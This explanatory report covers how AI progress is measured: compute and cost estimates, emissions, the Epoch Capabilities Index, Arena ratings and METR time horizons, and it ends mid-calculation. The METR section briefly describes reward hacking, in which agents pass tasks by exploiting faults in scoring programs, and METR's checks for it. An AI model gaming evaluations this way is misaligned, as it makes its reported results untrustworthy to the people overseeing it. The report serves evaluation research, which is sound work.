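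Fattorini and colleagues at Stanford acknowledge that slight changes in the weights can significantly affect the ranks of countries in the middle and lower part of the table. They suggest that a future version could let users test how much the treatment of missing data affects the results. Other ways of setting weights also have drawbacks, since equal weights are still a judgment about importance and weights from a statistical procedure are harder to interpret.

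The United States led the 2023 ranking by 30 points, so it would probably stay first under most changes to the default weights. The places below China could change much more easily, since only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. The United Arab Emirates came fifth, 0.18 points ahead of France.

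## Estimating training compute and cost when developers do not disclose them

Unlike papers, patents and investment rounds, the computing power used to train an AI model often leaves no public record. In a recent version of its database, Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%, and a training cost for only 225. Some developers publish their compute. For the others, Epoch's staff try to estimate it from the model's size, the chips used to train it or, failing those, its test scores.

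### Counting operations

A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

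*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, adds two refinements. If the developer trains the model on the same text several times, every repetition counts. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

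The formula is less accurate for small, old models. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, it gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. These tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in today's large models.

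### Counting chips

If the size of the model or its training data is secret, Epoch can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. For Llama 2-70B, this method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 8% below the operation count. Epoch prefers the operation count when it has enough information for both methods, because it usually has to guess the utilization. The database has a measured or calculated utilization for only 63 models.

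Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilization, the compute is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how the estimate changes if outsiders know the type of chip but are unsure about the number of chips, the training time and the utilization.

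| Uncertain input | Range | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 15,000 to 25,000 | 4.7 to 7.8 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 4.7 to 7.8 |
| Duration | 70 to 110 days | 4.8 to 7.6 |
| All three | Every value at its lowest or highest | 2.7 to 11.9 |

The last row spans a factor of 4.4, but the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer range is about 3.7 to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 2.3. The errors may not be independent, for example if the chip count and the duration come from the same leaked document.

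The peak speed can be uncertain too, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on a single chip, but not which number format they used. Epoch thinks the format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When outsiders know neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then uses that curve to estimate the compute corresponding to the undisclosed model's score. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks with anything it knows about the company's resources.

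Estimating compute from benchmark scores only works if the models get similar performance from the same compute. So when Epoch used the method on leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A company that discovers a better training technique will still appear to have used more compute than it did. The method also becomes less precise as a benchmark nears saturation, because the curve flattens and a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

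Epoch warns researchers not to use compute estimates derived from benchmark scores to study how compute affects those scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. The database records the estimation method for each model, so users can filter these estimates out.

### Confidence labels

Epoch gives each model a confidence label, which corresponds to a range that Epoch expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column shows each label's range for the example of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

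| Label | True value probably within a factor of | Interval for the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch still rates an estimate Confident if utilization is the only thing it has to guess. It rates the MedBERT estimate Likely because the number format is missing. The GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because Epoch relied on secondhand reports to estimate the training duration and hardware.

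These intervals describe broad categories, and Epoch doesn't calculate them for each model. The label covers parameters, dataset size and compute, and it reflects whichever is most uncertain, so a model with well-documented compute could have a low-confidence label because its dataset size is unknown. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the documentation, defined the labels only in words, such as "multiple assumptions which could be wrong". Epoch added the numerical intervals in June 2024, according to its changelog.

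Epoch AI uses a question mark to mark models on its graph whose compute estimates it labels "Speculative". Anyone who makes a new chart from the data has to add this warning again. The warning matters most when readers compare individual models, or when an estimate's uncertainty interval spans a legal compute threshold.

### From chip-hours to dollars

Cost estimates usually start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The example run used 43.2 million. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $86 million.

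The other approach is to estimate what the run cost a company that owns its chips. Epoch's separate guide to its chip cluster data, also titled *Estimation*, calculates the purchase price of a cluster by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 for servers, 1.23 for connecting the servers, and 0.85 for a discount, or about 1.71 overall. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the example cluster would cost about $1.03 billion. If the cluster lost its value evenly over four years, the run would use up about $63 million of that. Electricity might add $7 million.

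Epoch's database uses this second approach and gives costs in 2023 dollars. Epoch's older guide used 2020 dollars, so costs quoted from different versions may not be comparable. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) charts figures from Epoch's 2024 cost study.

Epoch AI tried both approaches for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and got $490 million each time. The match only partly confirms the estimate, because both calculations assume 246 million H100-hours. Epoch based that figure on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on xAI's often vague public statements about how much it had scaled up training. If the true number of chip-hours was half as large, both estimates are about double the true cost.

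The uncertainty is larger for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images. Multiplying the low values together gives a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. If the errors are independent, the likely range is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

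These figures cover only the final training run and exclude earlier experiments and salaries. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, so the cost of the final run is a poor guide to what a competitor would have to spend to develop a similar model.

### From chip-hours to carbon emissions

The AI Index's figure of 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent for Grok 4 also starts from chip-hours. Stanford HAI used a public calculator that takes the type of chip, the chip-hours, the cloud provider and the region. For H100 chips, it substituted the older A100. The basic formula is:

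emissions = chip-hours × power per chip × emissions per unit of electricity

Stanford's appendix doesn't show the multiplication, but it can be reconstructed. An A100 is rated at 0.4 kilowatts. Multiplying that by Epoch's 246 million chip-hours and 0.74 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour gives exactly 72,816 tons. The same power rating and emissions rate give Stanford's figure for Grok 3, 59,200 tons, if that model used 200 million chip-hours. The five digits therefore come from multiplying rounded inputs, not from a precise measurement.

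Epoch's own estimate for Grok 4 is 154,000 tons, more than twice as high.

| Input | Stanford (reconstructed) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Power per chip | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Other equipment | Not included | × 2.03 |
| Cooling and power conversion | Not included | × 1.2 |
| Average power as a share of peak | Not included | × 0.75 |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 0.74 kg | 0.49 kg |
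| Emissions | 72,816 tons | 154,000 tons |

Epoch's estimate is more convincing because it uses the power rating of the right chip, includes the rest of the data center, and takes its emissions factor from natural gas, which supplied the site where xAI trained Grok 4. Stanford chose regions based on the development team's location, which may not be where the chips were. But Epoch's multipliers are also approximate. Its combined multiplier for other equipment and cooling was 2.44 for Grok 4, while the standard formula in its database would give 1.97 for a 2025 model.

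### What developers have stopped publishing

In the first version of its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size.

Training code helps other researchers reproduce a model, but parameter count, dataset size and training duration matter more for estimating compute. Stanford reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld these details for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders then can't properly count the training operations and have to estimate the hardware used from leaks or satellite images.

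Missing disclosures can create a false trend, as in Stanford's chart of parameter counts. The largest reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford thinks the real numbers probably kept growing after the leading companies stopped reporting them. Stanford considers compute more reliable because outsiders can estimate it independently. They still need data to base an estimate on, however, and Stanford concedes that it can't fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese compute in recent years.

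The website *Power & grid demand* lists the eight largest training runs in Epoch AI's data. Grok 4 is first, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The list omits all Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and all 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. Some of the missing models may have estimates below the list's cutoff of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch probably has no estimate for most of them. In September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6, Epoch still named Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run.

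### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. The list of the largest runs puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at about six times as much.

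Epoch explains this by a change in how OpenAI allocated its compute. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as for post-training, which then refines its behavior. In 2024, researchers found ways to make models reason through problems, and these made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that a model trained with these techniques can reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could therefore get better results from a smaller model, and competition left it little time to try the techniques on one as large as GPT-4.5.

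This finding applies only to the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted. It also expected GPT-6 to use more than either for training, but nobody can check that prediction without a reliable estimate of GPT-6's training compute.

The growth of post-training also makes "training compute" harder to define. Epoch's guide to its methods puts compute for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column, while Epoch's field definitions include it in the total. This made little difference when post-training added about 1%. But Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger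 model that generated some of its training data.

### The effect on the trend line

Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That interval is much narrower than the intervals for individual models because random errors tend to cancel out when a trend is fitted to many models. An error that affects all recent models won't cancel out. If real utilization fell from 40% to 30% over five years and Epoch kept assuming 40%, it would estimate fivefold annual growth when the true rate was about 4.7-fold. That error is small, but missing models could cause a much larger one.

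Suppose a company trained a model in mid-2026 with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4 a year earlier. If Epoch had no estimate for it, the record on the chart would stay at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute would appear not to have grown that year even though it had grown on trend. A missing model can also change which models count as frontier, because a smaller one can take its place among the ten largest, or the five largest under Epoch's field definitions.

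Even a complete chart of the largest training runs wouldn't show how much compute the best models used. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have increased about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models of that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors.

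Filling gaps in compute data with estimates from benchmark scores could create the trend the data is meant to measure, because the method assumes that models with better scores used more compute. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search, so an estimate based on those scores and on older models would probably have wrongly shown that GPT-5 used more training compute.

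## Combining many benchmark scores into one measure of capability

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, GPT, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two strong recent models would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Charting progress over many years therefore requires combining benchmarks, and the result depends heavily on the method.

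### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, and DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work.

The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve links them to scores:

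expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens toward 0% far below that point and toward 100% far above it. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one. Psychologists use similar formulas, called item response theory, to score exams on which people answer different questions.

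Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so a program estimates both by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs without a score. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models had too little overlap with the rest.

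The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, Epoch's published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

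### An example with three models and two benchmarks

Suppose models A and B have taken an easy benchmark and a hard one, while model C has taken only the hard one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability | Capability after C's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 73% | 50% | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | Not tested at first, then 80% | 88% | 2 | 1.54 |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, A's score of 50% means a capability of 0, and B's 73% means a capability of 1. B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 1. A is one unit below that difficulty and scores 12%, so the hard benchmark's slope must be 2. C's 88% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit above that difficulty, at a capability of 2. The method can now predict that C would score 88% on the easy benchmark, which it has never taken, compared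 with A's 50%.

Then someone tests C on the easy benchmark, and it scores only 80%. No set of values fits all six scores exactly any more, so the program has to compromise. The best fit lowers C to 1.54, but it also lowers B to 0.85, although nobody has retested B. The hard benchmark's difficulty falls to 0.84 and its slope rises to 2.7. If A and B were the two reference models, fixed at 130 and 150, C would drop from 170 to 167. (The real procedure also applies a mild penalty to extreme values, which this calculation leaves out.)

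Old ECI scores shift for the same reason whenever Epoch adds data. The newest benchmarks probably cause the largest shifts. Few models do well on them at first, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. Better scores from later models correct the difficulty estimate, which changes the ECI score of every model tested on those benchmarks.

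### What the index shows about the rate of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It equals roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the published scale, depending on which of the two 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the reference. In a September 2026 data insight on the index, Epoch reported a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

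The method assumes nothing about how capability changes over time, so the fairly straight line it produced is a finding. The scores also agree well with METR's time horizons, which are measured in a different way. They explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

A single score doesn't show which kinds of tasks a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images and where Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things. An index with more coding benchmarks would favor Anthropic, and one with more image benchmarks would favor Google.

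ECI scores are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since the ECI isn't tied to anything outside the tests. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but admit that people's sense of that jump is vague.

### Averages and their versions

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose rankings appear in the State of AI Report, is a simpler measure that takes a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests. This is easy to understand, but an average can't adjust for a change in the difficulty of the tests.

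Suppose a model scores 90 on one test and 80 on another, for an average of 85. The first test is nearly saturated, so the firm replaces it with a harder one, on which the same model scores 20. The average falls to 50, though the model hasn't become worse. Similarly, scoring 55 on the new version doesn't make a rival weaker than a model that scored 70 on the old one. Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index in September 2026. A chart that joins scores from different versions would show drops or jumps that don't reflect changes in capability, unless somebody rescored the old models on the new tests.

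The ECI handles a new benchmark better because it estimates how hard the benchmark is. But making that estimate requires enough models with scores on both old and new benchmarks, and the estimate can be wrong.

The choice of index may not matter much for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* used the ECI to measure how far the models in academic papers trailed the best ones available. Two of its main results kept the same direction when it substituted the Artificial Analysis index, which was possible for 55% of 18,574 papers. But it had to reset its cutoff for each scale, to 5.0 points on the Artificial Analysis index and 94.7 on the scale of Arena, the website where users vote on models' answers.

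### The 2.7% lead over China

Arena's scale is also the source of a much-quoted claim in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Arena rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

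Arena's ratings resemble the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the scores would be 503 and 464, and the American lead would become 8.4%. If it subtracted 1,400, the lead would be 61%. These percentages aren't meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius.

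A difference in ratings does convert into an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

For a 39-point gap, this gives 56%. If users compared the two models' answers 100 times and always picked a winner, they should prefer Claude's about 56 times. The table converts several of Stanford's gaps the same way.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Stanford's percentage | Leader's expected win rate |
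|---|---|---|---|
| Closed against open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| United States against China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| United States against China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed against open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

Stanford gives two percentages for the last gap, probably because it divides 49 by the leader's rating in one passage and by the follower's in the other. The win rate also avoids this problem.

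A 56% win rate is a small lead, so Stanford's broader conclusion reasonably describes what Arena's users prefer. The lead is still larger than in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was almost level with the best American model. A near-even vote also does not prove that the models are about equally capable. If most users ask questions that both models answer well, the votes will be close even if one model is far better at difficult work.

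Arena's ratings may have other biases. Stanford cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can gain an advantage by privately testing variants of a model. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. Stanford used ratings with Arena's "style control" switched on, which adjusts for the effect of presentation on votes, so the raw share of votes could differ from 56%.

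### Whether any capability scale has equal units

Converting ratings into win rates solves the problem of the arbitrary zero. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a harder problem remains, because no scale of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. A chart can show that AI progress is accelerating or slowing down, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, only if one more point on its scale always means the same increase in capability.

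Lewis separates two steps. The first goes from a test score to the trait the test measures, and the second goes from that trait to the capability people care about. Neither step has to be exact to produce a ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better.

The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an increase from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and an increase from 88% to 98% counts as almost two. With a straight line, the second increase would count for less than half as much as the first. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the fit to the data was practically the same (0.864 and 0.868, where 1 is perfect).

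Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve fairly unimportant, since most reasonable choices would give a similar overall picture. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope, matters more. It allows the method to distinguish improvements in models from changes in the tests, and without it the data support little more than a ranking.

The tests change over time because their designers target tasks that current models do poorly on. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose faster from about mid-2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Many new benchmarks for math, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. If the index began to give more weight to the skills that the new models were best at, some of the acceleration could come from the change in tests. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes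 about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which fits this explanation.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Epoch fitted several curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. These results would be stronger confirmation if the measures were independent, but Lewis thinks the three share the same flaw, since they also join older, easier tests to newer ones that separate models more sharply. The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not show strong evidence of acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so it has no such join.

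Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The slopes may be steeper because the new tests really do separate models better, in which case the formula already accounts for this. Older tests may also appear to separate models less well because most of the models in the data score near the top of them.

Ho and colleagues report another awkward result. By their method, capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that jump less noticeable, or that there was too little data on the early models. Lewis attributes the sizes of the jumps to the formula itself.

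Even so, such indices can rank models, as long as the gaps between scores are larger than the errors. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' plain ranks, so most of the information in the index would remain even if its units meant nothing. Indices can also show that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which wasn't guaranteed, and they can be useful if they predict something outside the tests. Claims about very large differences are fairly safe too, because people can roughly order gaps that they can't measure. For example, it makes sense to say that the United States is much further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland, though no unit of democracy exists.

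For questions about AI's effects, Lewis prefers specific evidence, such as the number of security incidents or how much customers will pay for a better model. These measures have their own problems, but an amount in dollars has a meaning outside the test.

### Missing safety scores

All these methods depend on someone publishing results, and developers publish far more about capability than about safety. The AI Index's table of the safety benchmarks developers report for leading models is mostly empty. Stanford HAI also cites Reuel and colleagues, who found in 2025 that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was often sparse and becoming sparser, while outside researchers examined harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously.

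The gaps rule out a safety index built like the ECI, so readers of a tracker get a precise-looking line for capability and nothing comparable for safety. The formula can compare two models that took different tests only if results from other models link those tests. If one company reports only a test of harmful answers, another reports only a test of bias, and no other models link the two, the formula can't put their scores on one scale. The missing results may also be worse than the published ones, because companies choose what to report. But a missing result doesn't show that a model is unsafe, or even that nobody tested it.

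### Missing models and the Anthropic study

Public indices also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) gives an idea of how much this omission can matter. The researchers who spent eleven weeks at the company had access to its unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

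The Indian Express quotes METR's main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for a public model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Including these internal models rules out the argument that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The blog thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

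The factor of 1.9 compares two rates on the same scale, so unlike the 2.7% lead, it doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or the size of its units. But it is accurate only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represents less progress than one further down, the real acceleration was smaller. METR similarly cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

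The choice of method matters at least as much as random error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

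The starting period matters too. METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the earlier jump with Mythos may also reflect a low starting point, because Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast.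 METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed doesn't translate into the speed of a whole company.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with nonpublic data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. The study covers only one company, and a public index cannot show whether the unreleased models of Anthropic's competitors are ahead of their public ones by a similar amount.

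## How METR calculates time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is. METR instead measures the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its time horizons are in minutes or hours, which are meaningful outside the test, but they depend on which tasks METR chose and how well it timed the people.

METR proposed the time horizon in a paper whose first author was Thomas Kwa. When it announced the results, METR said that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. The time people took to complete a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

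### Choosing the tasks

The 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from three collections. HCAST supplies 157, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplies five long optimization problems from AI research, and SWAA supplies 66 very short software tasks. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in each. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

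Each task has to be self-contained, have a clear result that a program can check, and be one connected piece of work. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another fault.

METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in its training data. It asks developers not to train on the public ones.

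### Timing people

METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, while an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. The geometric mean suits a method that works with logarithms of time, and a single very slow attempt affects it less than it would an ordinary average.

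If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimate. When METR released TH1.1, it had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Task lengths are rough whether they come from individual attempts or researchers' estimates. In a March 2026 note on its statistical model, METR calculated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours or 32.

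METR also thinks the times are probably too long, because its contractors are new to each project. Ignoring failed attempts makes them shorter, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking failures into account would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but change the doubling time by less than 10%.

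### Running the models and checking for cheating

METR turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. METR uses a small development set of tasks to choose the scaffold and fix technical faults, then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set. It runs the agent six times per task according to its main page, and typically eight according to the March note. Each run has a time limit and a token limit.

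The runs should take about a day, but something usually breaks, and with the checks that follow, an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that runs out could fail a task it could otherwise complete.

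### Fitting the curve

After these checks, METR has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task. It relates the two with the same S-shaped function, σ, that the ECI uses:

predicted success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. If a task is as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted success is 50%. Predicted success falls as tasks get longer, and it falls faster when the slope is larger.

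Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the result is simply *h*. At 80%, the bracket equals ¼.

The curve describes an average over tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first task suite. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. In fitting the curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI models hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

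METR chooses *h* and β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed results most probable. A program maximizes this sum over all the tasks a model attempted:

log-likelihood = Σ *w* × [*S* × log *p* + (1 − *S*) × log(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the share of runs the model passed, *p* is the chance of success the curve predicts for that task, and *w* is the task's weight. A failure lowers the sum much more when the curve predicted almost certain success. With a weight of 1, a task the model always fails lowers the sum by 0.7 if the prediction was 50%, but by 6.9 if it was 99.9%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures can make the whole curve shallower.

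METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of ¼, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that is the only one in its family. Without the weights, the family would count 16 times as much, even though its tasks may all test nearly the same skill.

METR fits each model's curve separately, so testing a new model does not change the older models' horizons, unlike with the ECI. Published horizons change only if METR changes the tasks, the human times, the runs or the calculation.

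### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

In METR's March note, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. (The note gives a version adjusted for errors in the human times, 1 hour 16 minutes, and puts it 9% above the unadjusted value.) These two horizons determine the slope:

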